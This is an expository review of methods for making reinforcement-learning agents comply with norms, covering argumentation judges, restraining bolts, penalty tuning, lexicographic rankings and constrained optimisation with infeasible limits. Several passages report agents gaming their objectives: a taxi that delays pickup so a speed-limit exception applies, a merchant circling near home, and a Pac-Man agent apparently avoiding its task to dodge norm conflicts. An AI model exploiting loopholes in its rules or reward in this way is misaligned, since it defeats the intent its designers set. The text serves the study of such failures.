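The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a related system that counts every violation. The system replaces the supervisor's theorem prover with a "judge" that combines the views of several stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police. Each stakeholder has an avatar, a model that contains arguments about when a norm applies and records which arguments attack which others.

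The judge evaluates the state that an action leads to. Suppose a norm forbids stopping on the road and an autonomous taxi has just stopped there. The avatars supply these arguments:

- The vehicle is a taxi, which is an exception to the norm.
- There is a parking space nearby, which cancels the exception for taxis.

The judge first accepts every argument that no other argument attacks, then rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats the process with what is left. In this case nothing attacks the argument about the parking space, so the judge accepts it and rejects the exception for taxis. The norm therefore applies, and the taxi has violated it.

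The judge repeats this for each norm, scores each violation −1, and adds up the scores. The agent learns one Q-function for this total and another for its task. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses among them by task reward. If every action violates a norm, the agent still acts and applies the same rule. In the example where it must commit either five violations or two, it would choose two.

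Alcaraz also advises setting the discount factor for violations to 1 in tasks that end after a limited number of steps, so that distant but unavoidable violations count in full. The merchant would then enter the second dangerous area no matter how far away the other two were. Contrary to this advice, the thesis gives a discount factor of 0.99 for its own experiments.

Because the judge evaluates the outcome of an action, it could detect violations that a check beforehand would miss. If its facts included the ghosts that Pac-Man had eaten, it would penalise the accident on the power pellet. After training, the designer can remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' arguments private. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident to work out which norms applied.

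Alcaraz tested the system on a taxi in a 10-by-10 grid. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, with some exceptions. After two million training steps, the taxi committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points it could earn without violating a norm. These tests do not show what the system does in a deadlock, because the taxi could always complete its task without a violation.

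In another version of the task, the taxi lost no points for time spent before pickup. It learned to wait until the evening, when its passenger was running late and an exception to the speed limit applied, and then to drive fast. The taxi violated no norm, but the exception was not meant for drivers who make their own passengers late. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. Training on violations gives an agent a reason to look for exceptions as well as compliant routes.

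### Whether learned values really tie

Neufeld's second stage matters only if several actions have exactly the same compliance value. In theory, fighting and unloading have the same value, but the agent estimates these values from experience, and its estimates may differ.

Suppose both actions have a true compliance value of −1, the estimates start at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1. After n tries of an action, its estimate is −(1 − 0.9ⁿ). If the merchant has unloaded 30 times and fought 20 times, the estimates are −0.96 for unloading and −0.88 for fighting. The first stage then keeps only fighting because the merchant has tried it less often, and the number of violations does not affect the choice. More training brings both estimates closer to −1. But if the outcomes depend on chance, a constant learning rate keeps the estimates fluctuating, so an exact tie is unlikely.

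Ties between actions are more reliable at zero than in deadlocks, where every action has a negative value. If the estimates start at 0 and an action never leads to an unavoidable violation, every update leaves its value at exactly 0. The agent can then use the task reward to choose among fully compliant actions, as intended.

Estimating values from features can break ties, even those at zero, because one weight affects many states. This may be why Pac-Man never left its starting position in the full-sized maze. If staying there had a slightly better compliance value than moving, the points for food could not make up for it.

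Alcaraz points out that strict selection can discard an action because of a difference like that between 0.999 and 0.998, and proposes a margin δ. The agent keeps every action whose violation value is within δ of the best one. The thesis gives an example with three actions:

| Action | Violation value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Strict selection picks a. With δ = 0.3, the agent keeps a and c and then picks c for its higher task value.

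A margin cannot separate errors in the estimates from real differences. The value of −0.2 may be a learning error, or it may mean that c has a one in five chance of causing a violation. In one of Alcaraz's tests, a taxi with δ = 1 cut across the pavement to get a higher reward, while the strict version did not. The margin also applies at every step, so an agent that accepts an extra 0.3 expected violations at each of ten steps may end up with three more violations than necessary.

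Adding up violations, as the judge does, makes the merchant's choice in a deadlock more reliable. Fighting then has a value of −2 and unloading −1, a gap large enough that small errors do not change the choice. The margin δ would have to be well below 1, because δ = 1 would let the merchant fight again.

### Learning the norms from demonstrations

All these methods require somebody to write the norms down. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent infer them by watching others who already comply. For each state, it applies these rules:

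- If the demonstrators always take the same action, that action is obligatory.
- If they take different actions, each of those actions is permitted.
- Any action that nobody takes is forbidden, unless the agent receives instructions or evidence to the contrary.

The agent then learns its task by ordinary Q-learning, but it only has to choose where several actions are permitted. In a simulated supermarket, for example, shoppers may take either of two routes from the entrance to the baskets. The agent learns which route is better at the entrance, and along each route it repeats what the shoppers did. Scheutz and Little report that their agent learned faster than standard methods and committed no violations.

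In norm-guided training, by contrast, the agent has to commit violations to learn that they are bad. But the inferred rules may not be the real norms. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action may look obligatory only because it is the most efficient, or forbidden because nobody had a reason to take it.

With these rules, the agent cannot recognise a deadlock. If a demonstrator was in a state where every action violated a norm and chose the least bad action, the agent records that action as obligatory. It may well behave correctly in that state, but it has no record that the action violated anything, so it has no reason to avoid the state in future.

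In a state that no demonstrator visited, the default rule forbids every action and does not rank them. Scheutz and Little assume that every action has a predictable result, so an agent that only copies demonstrated actions stays in states that demonstrators visited. If the agent slipped or another shopper pushed it into a different state, the rule would forbid every action, even where the real norms allowed several.

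## Setting penalties when norms conflict

Norm-guided training uses the same penalty for every non-compliant action, so the agent cannot learn that one norm matters more than another. A *normative restraining bolt* attaches a separate penalty to each norm. The designer then has to find penalties that produce the right behaviour when the norms conflict with each other or with the task.

### A penalty for each norm

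*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a training method based on the restraining bolts that keep droids obedient in Star Wars. In one example, a robot learns to serve drinks and snacks at a party. Its owner wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol, but the robot has no data on the guests' ages or what they have already received. The bolt has this data and gives the robot an extra reward when the events so far satisfy the owner's rule.

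Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapted the method to norms. For each norm, the designer writes down the condition under which an agent violates it. The conditions are in LTL over finite traces, a version of linear temporal logic for runs that end. There are three kinds of obligation:

- If the agent must do p whenever q holds, the violation condition is "eventually, q and not p".
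- If q obliges the agent to keep p true until a deadline, the condition is "eventually, q holds and then p fails before the deadline".
- If q obliges the agent to achieve p before a deadline, the condition is "eventually, q holds and then p stays false until the deadline".

Bolts can therefore handle deadlines, which Neufeld's earlier systems left out.

A program turns each condition into an *automaton*, a small machine that moves between a few states as events occur. Suppose the merchant must reach the market before sunset. The automaton needs only three states, which we can call "nothing due", "visit due" and "violated". It starts in "nothing due" and moves to "visit due" when the merchant sets out from home. If the sun sets before the merchant reaches the market, it moves to "violated", and the agent pays that norm's penalty rᵢ. The reward for each step is

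R′ = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ

where the sum covers the norms whose automata enter their violated state at that step. The agent also receives the current state of every automaton as part of its own state. Otherwise a merchant in the forest could not tell whether it still had to visit the market.

An automaton that reaches "violated" would stay there without a reset, so Neufeld and colleagues reset it after each violation. If the norm obliges the agent to keep something true until a deadline, the automaton returns to its previous state, so the agent is penalized again for each further step in breach. Otherwise, the automaton returns to its initial state. If it were not reset, the merchant would also have walked through the second dangerous area, because it would have received no further penalty after the first.

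Separate penalties also handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another norm has been violated. Neufeld and colleagues gave the pacifist merchant a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload when attacked. The merchant therefore loses 5 points if it unloads in the first area and 125 if it fights. The trained merchant unloaded there and avoided the second area. A permission works as a reward that cancels a penalty. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for extracting wood but got them back if it had no wood yet, and it extracted wood exactly once.

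The agent needs no theorem prover during training, since each automaton is just a table of transitions. But the bolt covers only regulative norms, so if unloading counts as negotiating, the designer has to write that into the violation condition or the labels.

### Why the bolt penalises violations

De Giacomo and colleagues reward an agent for satisfying a rule. Neufeld and colleagues found that this backfires with conditional norms, because an agent satisfies such a norm whenever its condition does not hold. If extracting wood is forbidden, the merchant earns the reward at every step where it does not extract any, even if there is no tree nearby. It can therefore collect more rewards by making its journey longer.

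Neufeld and colleagues worked through a small example with γ = 0.9. The merchant is in a dangerous area, with a rock, a tree and the market ahead. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts, 100 for each one it unloads at the market, and r for each step that complies with the ban on extracting wood. It has three options:

- It can extract only the ore and reach the market, which takes ten steps.
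- It can also extract the wood, losing r once.
- It can stay where it is and keep trying to escape, which always fails. After 15 attempts the game ends with a loss of 50 points, but the merchant has earned r at every step.

The merchant leaves the wood alone only if r exceeds the wood's value, which is 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.14. It goes to the market rather than staying put only if r is below 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions. A different discount factor γ might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the merchant's main task.

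If the designer instead subtracts a penalty for extracting wood, that penalty must exceed 103.14, by the same calculation. It has no upper limit, because staying in the dangerous area no longer earns anything.

Penalties have an opposite weakness in that an agent can avoid them by doing nothing. When the only norm was to stay out of dangerous areas and the merchant did not have to keep moving, it circled near its home until time ran out.

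### Solving for the penalties

De Giacomo and colleagues left the question of how large the bolt's rewards should be outside the scope of their paper, and Neufeld and colleagues at first set their penalties by trial and error. Setting penalties is harder when norms conflict, because the right penalty for one norm depends on the penalties for the others.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, compute the penalties from a ranking of the norms. ("MORL" stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning.) They treat each norm as a separate objective, so every policy has a list of values, one for its expected violations of each norm and one for the task. The method has three steps:

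1. It computes the *convex hull*, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of penalties.
2. It selects the policy that is lexicographically best on expected violations, with the task ranked last.
3. It solves a linear program for the penalties with the smallest total that make this policy score higher than every other policy in the hull.

A made-up example shows how the last step works. Suppose the merchant's top norm is to reach the market before sunset, and its second norm is to stay out of dangerous areas:

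| Plan | Missed deadlines | Dangerous areas entered | Task points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Rich route | 0 | 2 | 80 |

The short route is best under the ranking. Let m be the penalty for missing the deadline and d the penalty for entering a dangerous area. The short route beats the rich one if 30 − d > 80 − 2d, so d must exceed 50. It beats staying at home if 30 − d > −m, so m must exceed d − 30, which is more than 20 when d exceeds 50. The smallest penalties that work are just over 20 for missing the deadline, which violates the top norm, and just over 50 for entering a dangerous area, which violates the lower one. The top norm needs a smaller penalty because the task reward already favours going to the market.

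If a cautious designer raised d to 500 and left m at 20, the merchant would stay home and miss the deadline, which goes against the ranking. Penalties found this way measure how much pressure each norm needs in a particular environment, so they are a poor guide to the norms' importance.

Neufeld and colleagues ran the method on the merchant's real map with the same two norms. It set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The trained merchant crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second and reached the market before sunset. For the pacifist norms, the method set penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the earlier hand-set values of 5 and 120.

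The merchant also learns a separate Q-function for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. Suspending a norm may require solving the linear program again, but not recomputing the convex hull. In one test, a permission to extract wood took effect after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree and took wood from the second.

The drawback is that computing the hull can take a lot of time and memory, because in the worst case it contains every possible policy. With 5 actions and 20 states, there are 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) policies, and each automaton multiplies the number of states. For the merchant's two conflicting norms, the computation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

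### The car that never leaves the garage

Even with unlimited memory, a strict ranking of norms can produce absurd behaviour when the environment involves risk. Suppose a self-driving car's highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some chance of a collision, so the car never leaves the garage. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) use this example in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* to argue that an agent needs some margin for error when it ranks norms.

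The 2025 method would find the penalties that keep the car parked. If a trip is worth 10 points and has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the collision penalty would be just over 10 million points.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the assumption behind such rankings as an axiom, which they call Safety First. Let o† be the unsafe outcome and let p and q be any two lotteries over safe outcomes. Then for every probability ε > 0,

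εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q

where ≺ means "is worse than". So any chance of the unsafe outcome makes an option worse than every safe one, even if p is much better than q. This violates *continuity*, the axiom that allows a single number to represent an agent's preferences. Continuity requires that if p is better than q and q is better than o†, some mixture of p and o† is exactly as good as q. Under Safety First, every such mixture is worse than q unless the chance of o† is zero. No single penalty is therefore large enough for all environments, since a small enough risk would always be worth taking.

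Shakerinava and colleagues consider Safety First a reasonable axiom for critical safety requirements. They illustrate it with an agent that gives up a high reward when another route is safer, and takes the higher reward when both routes are equally safe. But two real journeys almost never have exactly the same risk of collision, so if a car followed the axiom, its lower-ranked norms and its passenger's wishes would hardly ever affect its choice.

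Better learning algorithms do not solve this problem. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that provably converge to lexicographically optimal policies. They could spare a designer from calculating penalties, but the car would still stay in the garage because that is the optimal policy under the ranking.

The designer could allow slack on the higher-ranked norms, as Alcaraz does with the margin δ. Thresholded orderings similarly ignore improvements on an objective once it reaches a set level. However, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that versions of Q-learning with thresholds perform very poorly in most cases. The values these versions are meant to learn depend on past events as well as the current state.

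### A softer ranking

Neufeld and colleagues chose to search for penalties by trial. They train agents with different penalties, watch how the agents behave, and keep the penalties that produce the best behaviour according to a score:

ζ = E[G / r_max] + Σᵢ b^w(i) · E[fᵢ]

Here G is the agent's return from the task in one episode and r_max is the highest possible reward. The term fᵢ equals (maxViol − violᵢ)/maxViol, where violᵢ is the number of times the agent violates norm i in an episode and maxViol is the largest number possible. So fᵢ is 1 if the agent never violates norm i and 0 if it does so as often as possible. The exponent w(i) is the rank of norm i. More important norms have higher numbers, and two norms may share a rank.

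The base b determines how strict the ranking is. For two norms one rank apart, a policy that violates the higher norm one percentage point more often scores better if it violates the lower norm more than b percentage points less often. At b = 1, the ranks make no difference. If b is large enough, the best policy is the same as under a strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10.

Suppose driving the car to its destination earns 0.9 of the highest possible reward, staying in the garage earns nothing, and avoiding collisions is the only norm, with rank 1. If the chance of a collision is c, driving scores 0.9 + b(1 − c) and staying scores b, so the car should drive if c < 0.9/b. With a base of b = 10, the car would drive even if the chance of a collision were just under 9%. A base that works for a game may therefore be far too low where people can get hurt. A designer who would accept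 only one collision in a million trips needs b = 900,000.

The base affects only the choice among trained agents. During training, an agent receives its ordinary reward minus the penalties. For each set of norms, Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000, using a search program to propose new penalties based on earlier results. In each trial, they trained five policies and tested each for 1,000 games.

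For the merchant, the search found different penalties than the 2025 method did, but the merchant learned the same policy with either set. The 2025 method looks for the smallest penalties that work.

The search needs far less memory than computing the convex hull, but it takes a lot of processor time. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single core, so 500 policies would take about 2,500 hours. The search is also unsuited to rare violations. If an agent violates a norm once in a million games, the 5,000 test games of a trial would probably include no violations, so the results would not distinguish a slightly dangerous agent from a safe one.

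### One norm demands a ghost and another forbids it

Neufeld and colleagues tested the approach on Pac-Man in a maze of 5 by 18 cells, with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. They combined the vegan ban on eating ghosts with a conflicting "hungry" norm, which has higher priority and requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.

Pac-Man is not in deadlock at first, because it can usually wait without violating either norm while its score is below 100. But to win, it has to eat all the food, which in any normal game takes its score past 100. By then, it has either eaten a ghost, which violates the ban, or not eaten one, which violates the demand. An agent that plays well therefore violates at least one norm per game, and according to the ranking, it should violate the ban.

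Neufeld and colleagues used two neural-network methods instead of a table of Q-values. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates the Q-value of each action. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) adjusts the probability of each action and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Both networks received 83 features of the game plus the states of the automata.

After the search, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new policies with each method and tested each policy for 10,000 games. The violations in this table are averages per game:

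| Norms | Method | Demand violated | Ban violated | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 0.7270 | 3.6440 | 85% | 1498.44 |
| None | DQN | 0.6469 | 3.7116 | 84% | 1490.06 |
| Demand and ban | PPO | 0.0362 | 1.0319 | 82% | 908.84 |
| Demand and ban | DQN | 0.4060 | 0.0933 | 18% | 44.24 |

The PPO agent did almost exactly what the ranking requires. It typically ate one ghost, avoided the others and won. It averaged 1.07 violations per game, close to the minimum of 1 for an agent that plays on past 100 points. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate a ghost but still violated the demand.

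The DQN agent has fewer violations in total, about 0.50 per game, but this is a bad sign because it often avoided the conflict by failing at the task. An agent can violate the demand at most once per game, so the share of games with any violation is at most 0.4060 + 0.0933 = 0.4993. Pac-Man therefore violated neither norm in at least half of the DQN agent's games. In those games, it ate no ghosts and did not reach 100 points without eating one, so its score never reached 100.

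Neufeld and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. It is an inference from their averages, and it depends on the program counting violations as the paper defines them. The low share of wins and the average score of 44.24 fit it well. The averages do not show whether Pac-Man was deliberately stalling or just playing badly, or whether all 20 policies behaved alike. They could combine a few good policies with many that hardly ever reached 100.

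The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DQN because Neufeld and colleagues had used PPO to search for these penalties. But DQN had already done much worse than PPO in preliminary runs with penalties set by hand.

This escape is possible because the demand's deadline is a score, which Pac-Man can put off indefinitely by not scoring. If the norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost within 100 steps, waiting would eventually violate it. Total violations are therefore a misleading measure of how well an agent handles a conflict, unless the designer also checks whether it did its task. The score ζ includes task performance. If r_max is the maximum game score of 1795 and Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts, the PPO results in the table give a higher ζ than the DQN results at any base of 1 or more.

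When DQN had to learn from images of the game instead of prepared features, it learned the demand and the ban separately but failed when they were combined. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay before the penalty for violating the demand. Pac-Man receives that penalty only when its score reaches 100, so DQN has difficulty learning that the cause was not eating a ghost earlier, especially when eating it would have brought an immediate penalty.

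### Standing still after eating a ghost

In another test, Neufeld and colleagues kept both norms and added a contrary-to-duty obligation requiring Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. They had checked a similar norm on a single saved deadlock in 2021, but this time the agent had to learn to follow the new one.

| Method | Demand violated | Ban violated | Failed to stop | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
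| PPO | 0.0331 | 1.0987 | 0.0032 | 90% |
| DQN | 0.1193 | 0.8600 | 0 | 77% |

Agents trained without norms failed to stop about 3.4 times per game. With the penalties, the PPO agent failed about once in 310 games and the DQN agent never did. Both still ate about one ghost per game, as the conflict requires.

Surprisingly, DQN's share of wins rose from 18% to 77% after the extra norm was added. The penalties for this test also came from a search with PPO, so a mismatch between penalties and learning method cannot fully explain DQN's earlier failure. However, the new search produced new penalties for all the norms, and the improvement may come from those rather than from the obligation to stop.

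### How strict the ranking should be

To see how the base b affects the choice of penalties, Neufeld and colleagues used a version in which Pac-Man may eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, and still has to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. Pac-Man can now satisfy both norms by eating a blue ghost early. The researchers used the agents already trained in the search to calculate which penalties would have scored best at different values of b.

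As the base b rose, the selected agents missed the deadline, the higher-ranked demand, only slightly less often, but they ate many more forbidden orange ghosts. Presumably an agent that eats whichever ghost is nearer is a little more likely to meet the deadline than one that waits for a blue ghost. The average score also rose with b, because orange ghosts are worth points too. This is a milder form of the garage problem, where strictly ranking the norms means doing much worse on one for a tiny gain on another.

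The analysis uses only penalties from a search for the best score at b = 10. A new search at another base might have found better penalties for that base.

The search also has trouble finding the best penalties at b = 10. For the same norms, Neufeld and colleagues tested an alternative set of penalties on newly trained DQN agents:

| Penalties | Demand violated | Orange ghosts eaten | Games won | Average score |
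|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the search | 0.1725 | 0.2060 | 89% | 1222.65 |
| Alternative | 0.0776 | 0.0520 | 90% | 1182.01 |

The alternative penalties led to fewer violations of both norms and a loss of only 41 points. They would also have had a higher ζ at b = 10, where the demand's share of the score is multiplied by 100 because it has rank 2. The search may have missed them because five policies per trial are too few to average out chance differences between training runs. The best of 100 trials will usually look better than it really is, so Neufeld and colleagues retrained the agents before reporting results.

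## Constrained policies when the constraints cannot be met

A designer who trains an agent with penalties has to work out how large each penalty should be. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the designer sets a limit on violations instead, and the learning algorithm finds the penalties. The usual theory assumes that some policy can stay within the limit.

### Limits in place of penalties

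Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition. The designer adds cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ and limits d₁, …, dₘ to an ordinary Markov decision process. The expected discounted cost of a policy π is

Jᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

A policy is *feasible* if Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward J(π). To represent norms, Cᵢ could be 1 when the agent violates norm i and 0 otherwise.

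One of their experiments shows why a designer might prefer limits to penalties. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, its constraint cost was very high. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn reward.

If no policy meets the constraints, the problem has no solution, and its definition leaves open what the agent should do. Most theorists assume this case away. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that there is a *strictly safe* policy, whose expected cost c⁰ is below the limit d. If the agent knows such a policy, it can with high probability learn without ever exceeding the limit. If it knows only the value of c⁰, it can still keep its total excess cost below a fixed bound, however long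 it trains.

Both results depend on the margin d − c⁰. Halving the margin doubles the main term in the bound on the reward the agent loses while learning. If no policy meets the limit, there is no margin and neither result applies. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the assumption that a margin exists mild, because we usually know of a policy well within the limit. That is plausible for a robot that can stay switched off, but less so for the merchant, who has to keep moving towards the market.

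### Average limits and single violations

A limit on expected cost does not forbid any particular action. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a policy may take actions whose cost is far above the limit if it does so rarely enough.

For the same reason, a deadlock need not make the whole problem infeasible. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance of reaching a deadlock on each trip and incurs no cost on other trips. In the deadlock, it can take an action that costs 1 or a more rewarding one that costs 4. Its expected cost per trip is then 0.01 or 0.04, both within a limit of 0.05.

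But the limit also gives the robot no reason to take the least-violating action. It can take the action with a cost of 4 and stay within the limit, so it does. With a limit of 0.02, it can still take that action in a third of its deadlocks. Only a limit of exactly 0.01 makes it always choose the lower-cost action, and no policy can meet a lower limit. To get the least-violating action in every deadlock, a designer would need to know the lowest achievable cost in advance.

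### A limit that no policy can meet

Suppose an agent makes a single choice per episode between two actions, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1:

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bold | 1 | 0.5 |

Choosing at random between them does not help, since every mixture costs at least 0.3.

The *Lagrangian method* is a common way to solve constrained problems. It turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0, called the *multiplier*. The agent maximises

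J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where J_C(π) is the expected cost. After each change of policy, the algorithm updates the multiplier with a step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

The multiplier therefore rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the example, the cautious action scores −0.2λ and the bold action scores 1 − 0.4λ, so the agent prefers the cautious action once λ exceeds 5.

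Suppose λ starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The bold action exceeds the limit by 0.4, so each update adds 0.04, and λ reaches 5 after 125 updates. The agent then switches to the cautious action, which still exceeds the limit by 0.2, so each update adds 0.02. After 10,000 more updates λ is 205, and it will keep growing as long as training continues.

The agent thus ends up with the least-violating action, and nothing in its behaviour indicates that the limit is impossible to meet. With a feasible limit of 0.4, the multiplier would fall whenever the agent took the cautious action and rise whenever it took the bold one, so it would stay close to 5. The agent would take each action about half the time, for an average cost of 0.4.

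### The multiplier as a warning

*On the Convergence Time of Dual Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Programs* (2015) proves that the multiplier is always at least its starting value plus α times the sum of the excesses so far. The proof uses only the update rule, so it also applies here. If every policy exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the multiplier grows without bound.

If a strictly safe policy exists, the best multiplier is at most (J* − J⁰)/m, where J* is the highest expected reward within the limit, J⁰ is the reward of the strictly safe policy, and m is the margin by which that policy stays within the limit. With the limit of 0.4, the bound is (0.5 − 0)/0.1 = 5, which is the value where the multiplier settles.

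A designer can use this bound to check a belief about the margin. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designer believes that some policy has a margin of at least 0.05, the best multiplier is at most 1/0.05 = 20. A multiplier that passes 20 and keeps rising suggests that the designer is wrong about the margin, but this isn't proof, because the multiplier can overshoot its best value during training.

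The multiplier may also grow early in training because the agent has not yet learned to meet a feasible constraint. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes this for a constraint that requires a minimum level of task success. A rising multiplier is therefore better evidence of infeasibility if the constraint violation has stopped shrinking.

The same paper warns that large multipliers can make learning unstable, and proposes changing the relative weights of reward and cost so that their combined value stays bounded. One way is to divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. A designer could also cap the multiplier, but with a cap below 5, the agent in the example would take the bold action forever.

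### Several impossible limits

With one impossible limit, the Lagrangian method is pushed towards the lowest cost. With several, it has to make a compromise, which is not always the one a designer would choose. Suppose an agent has two limits, both zero, and two actions with equal rewards:

| Action | Cost under norm 1 | Cost under norm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 3 |

Each norm has its own multiplier, λ₁ or λ₂. The agent takes x while λ₁ is less than 3λ₂, but taking x raises λ₁, so it eventually switches to y. Taking y raises λ₂ three times as fast as taking x raises λ₁, so the agent soon returns to x. In the long run, it takes x nine times for every y.

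The average violation is then 0.9 for norm 1 and 0.3 for norm 2, a total of 1.2. If the agent always took x, the total would be only 1. The method minimises the sum of the squares instead, which is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 for the mixture and 1 for x alone. The mixture also depends on the units. If the designer measured violations of norm 2 on a scale where y scored 1, the agent would take each action half the time.

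The policy never converges, because the agent keeps switching between x and y. If training stops just after a switch to y, the resulting agent always takes y.

This calculation covers only one small case. The nearest general result is for control systems whose requirements become impossible to meet after a disruption. *Resilient Control* (2020) relaxes the requirements and assigns penalties for violating them. It proves that, under a balance condition, the compromise optimises control performance together with the expected penalty for violations. The result applies to problems that reduce to convex optimisation, and the designer has to supply the penalties. It does not show that an ordinary Lagrangian method would find a good compromise for a learning agent.

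### Recovery steps

Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm, *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. It restricts each update to a *trust region*, a set of policies close to the current one, and looks there for the policy with the highest expected reward that also meets the limit. If it finds none, it takes a *recovery step*:

θ ← θ − √(2δ / (bᵀF⁻¹b)) · F⁻¹b

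Here θ contains the policy's parameters, b is the gradient of the expected cost, F measures how strongly changes in the parameters alter the policy, and δ is the size of the trust region. The reward does not appear in the formula, so the step serves only to reduce the expected cost. The square root makes the step as long as the trust region allows.

To a first approximation, the step lowers the expected cost by √(2δ · bᵀF⁻¹b). If the cost exceeds the limit by more than that, no policy in the trust region meets the limit. This can happen because the limit is impossible to meet or because the current policy is still far from it. Achiam and colleagues designed the step for the second case, where approximation errors have led to a bad update.

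If the limit is impossible to meet, CPO would keep taking recovery steps. In the example with the cautious and bold actions, it would end up at the cautious action, as the Lagrangian method does. A designer could treat a long run of recovery steps as a warning, like a growing multiplier. But the formula covers only a single limit. If two limits conflict, a step that lowers one cost may raise the other.

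Even when an update can meet the limit in CPO's approximation, the new policy may exceed it. Achiam and colleagues prove that the excess is at most

√(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. In their experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, but *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that it failed to satisfy the constraints in later tests by other researchers.

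Several researchers have since changed the recovery step, and their versions would behave differently if the limit were impossible:

- *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* continues the recovery until the cost has fallen to a threshold below the limit. If the limit is impossible, the agent never returns to normal training.
- *ACPO* (2023) also uses the reward gradient, so that the agent gives up less reward while it recovers. With an impossible limit, the agent might therefore stop short of the lowest cost.
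- *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the cost in unusually bad episodes as well as the average. It restores the average first, so if the average limit is impossible, it never works on the bad episodes.

### Relaxing limits at a price

A designer can also let the algorithm relax a limit and charge it for doing so. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes this method, called *resilient constrained learning*, and credits it to Hounie and colleagues. Applied to an agent with one limit, it would maximise

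J(π) − (β/2)u², subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + u

where u ≥ 0 is the amount of relaxation and β sets its price. The best relaxation for a given multiplier is u = λ/β. For the cautious and bold actions with a limit of 0.1, different prices have these results:

| β | Share of bold actions | Expected cost | Relaxation u | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 5 |
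| 30 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6 |

The multiplier now settles at a finite value, and the designer can read from u how far the policy is from the original limit. But the agent takes the least-violating action every time only if the penalty is high enough, at least 25 in this example.

A relaxation does not prove that the limit was impossible to meet, either. The quadratic penalty is almost zero for small relaxations, so the agent also relaxes limits it could meet. For example, with β = 20 and a limit of 0.3, the agent could comply by always taking the cautious action, but it always takes the bold one and relaxes the limit by 0.2.

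A penalty of κu, which is proportional to u, avoids this. If κ is above 5, the agent leaves the limit of 0.3 unchanged and relaxes the limit of 0.1 by 0.2, the smallest amount possible. The designer has to set κ higher than any multiplier that a feasible version of the problem would need, but usually does not know that value beforehand.

When there are several limits, the penalty for relaxing each one determines how the agent divides the violations among them. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) proves that at the best relaxation, the gain from relaxing slightly further equals the added penalty. With quadratic penalties, the limits that are hardest to enforce are relaxed the most. In the example with x and y, equal quadratic penalties give the same nine-to-one mixture as the Lagrangian method, while with equal proportional penalties the agent always takes x. Choosing a penalty is therefore much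 like choosing how to measure violations in a deadlock.

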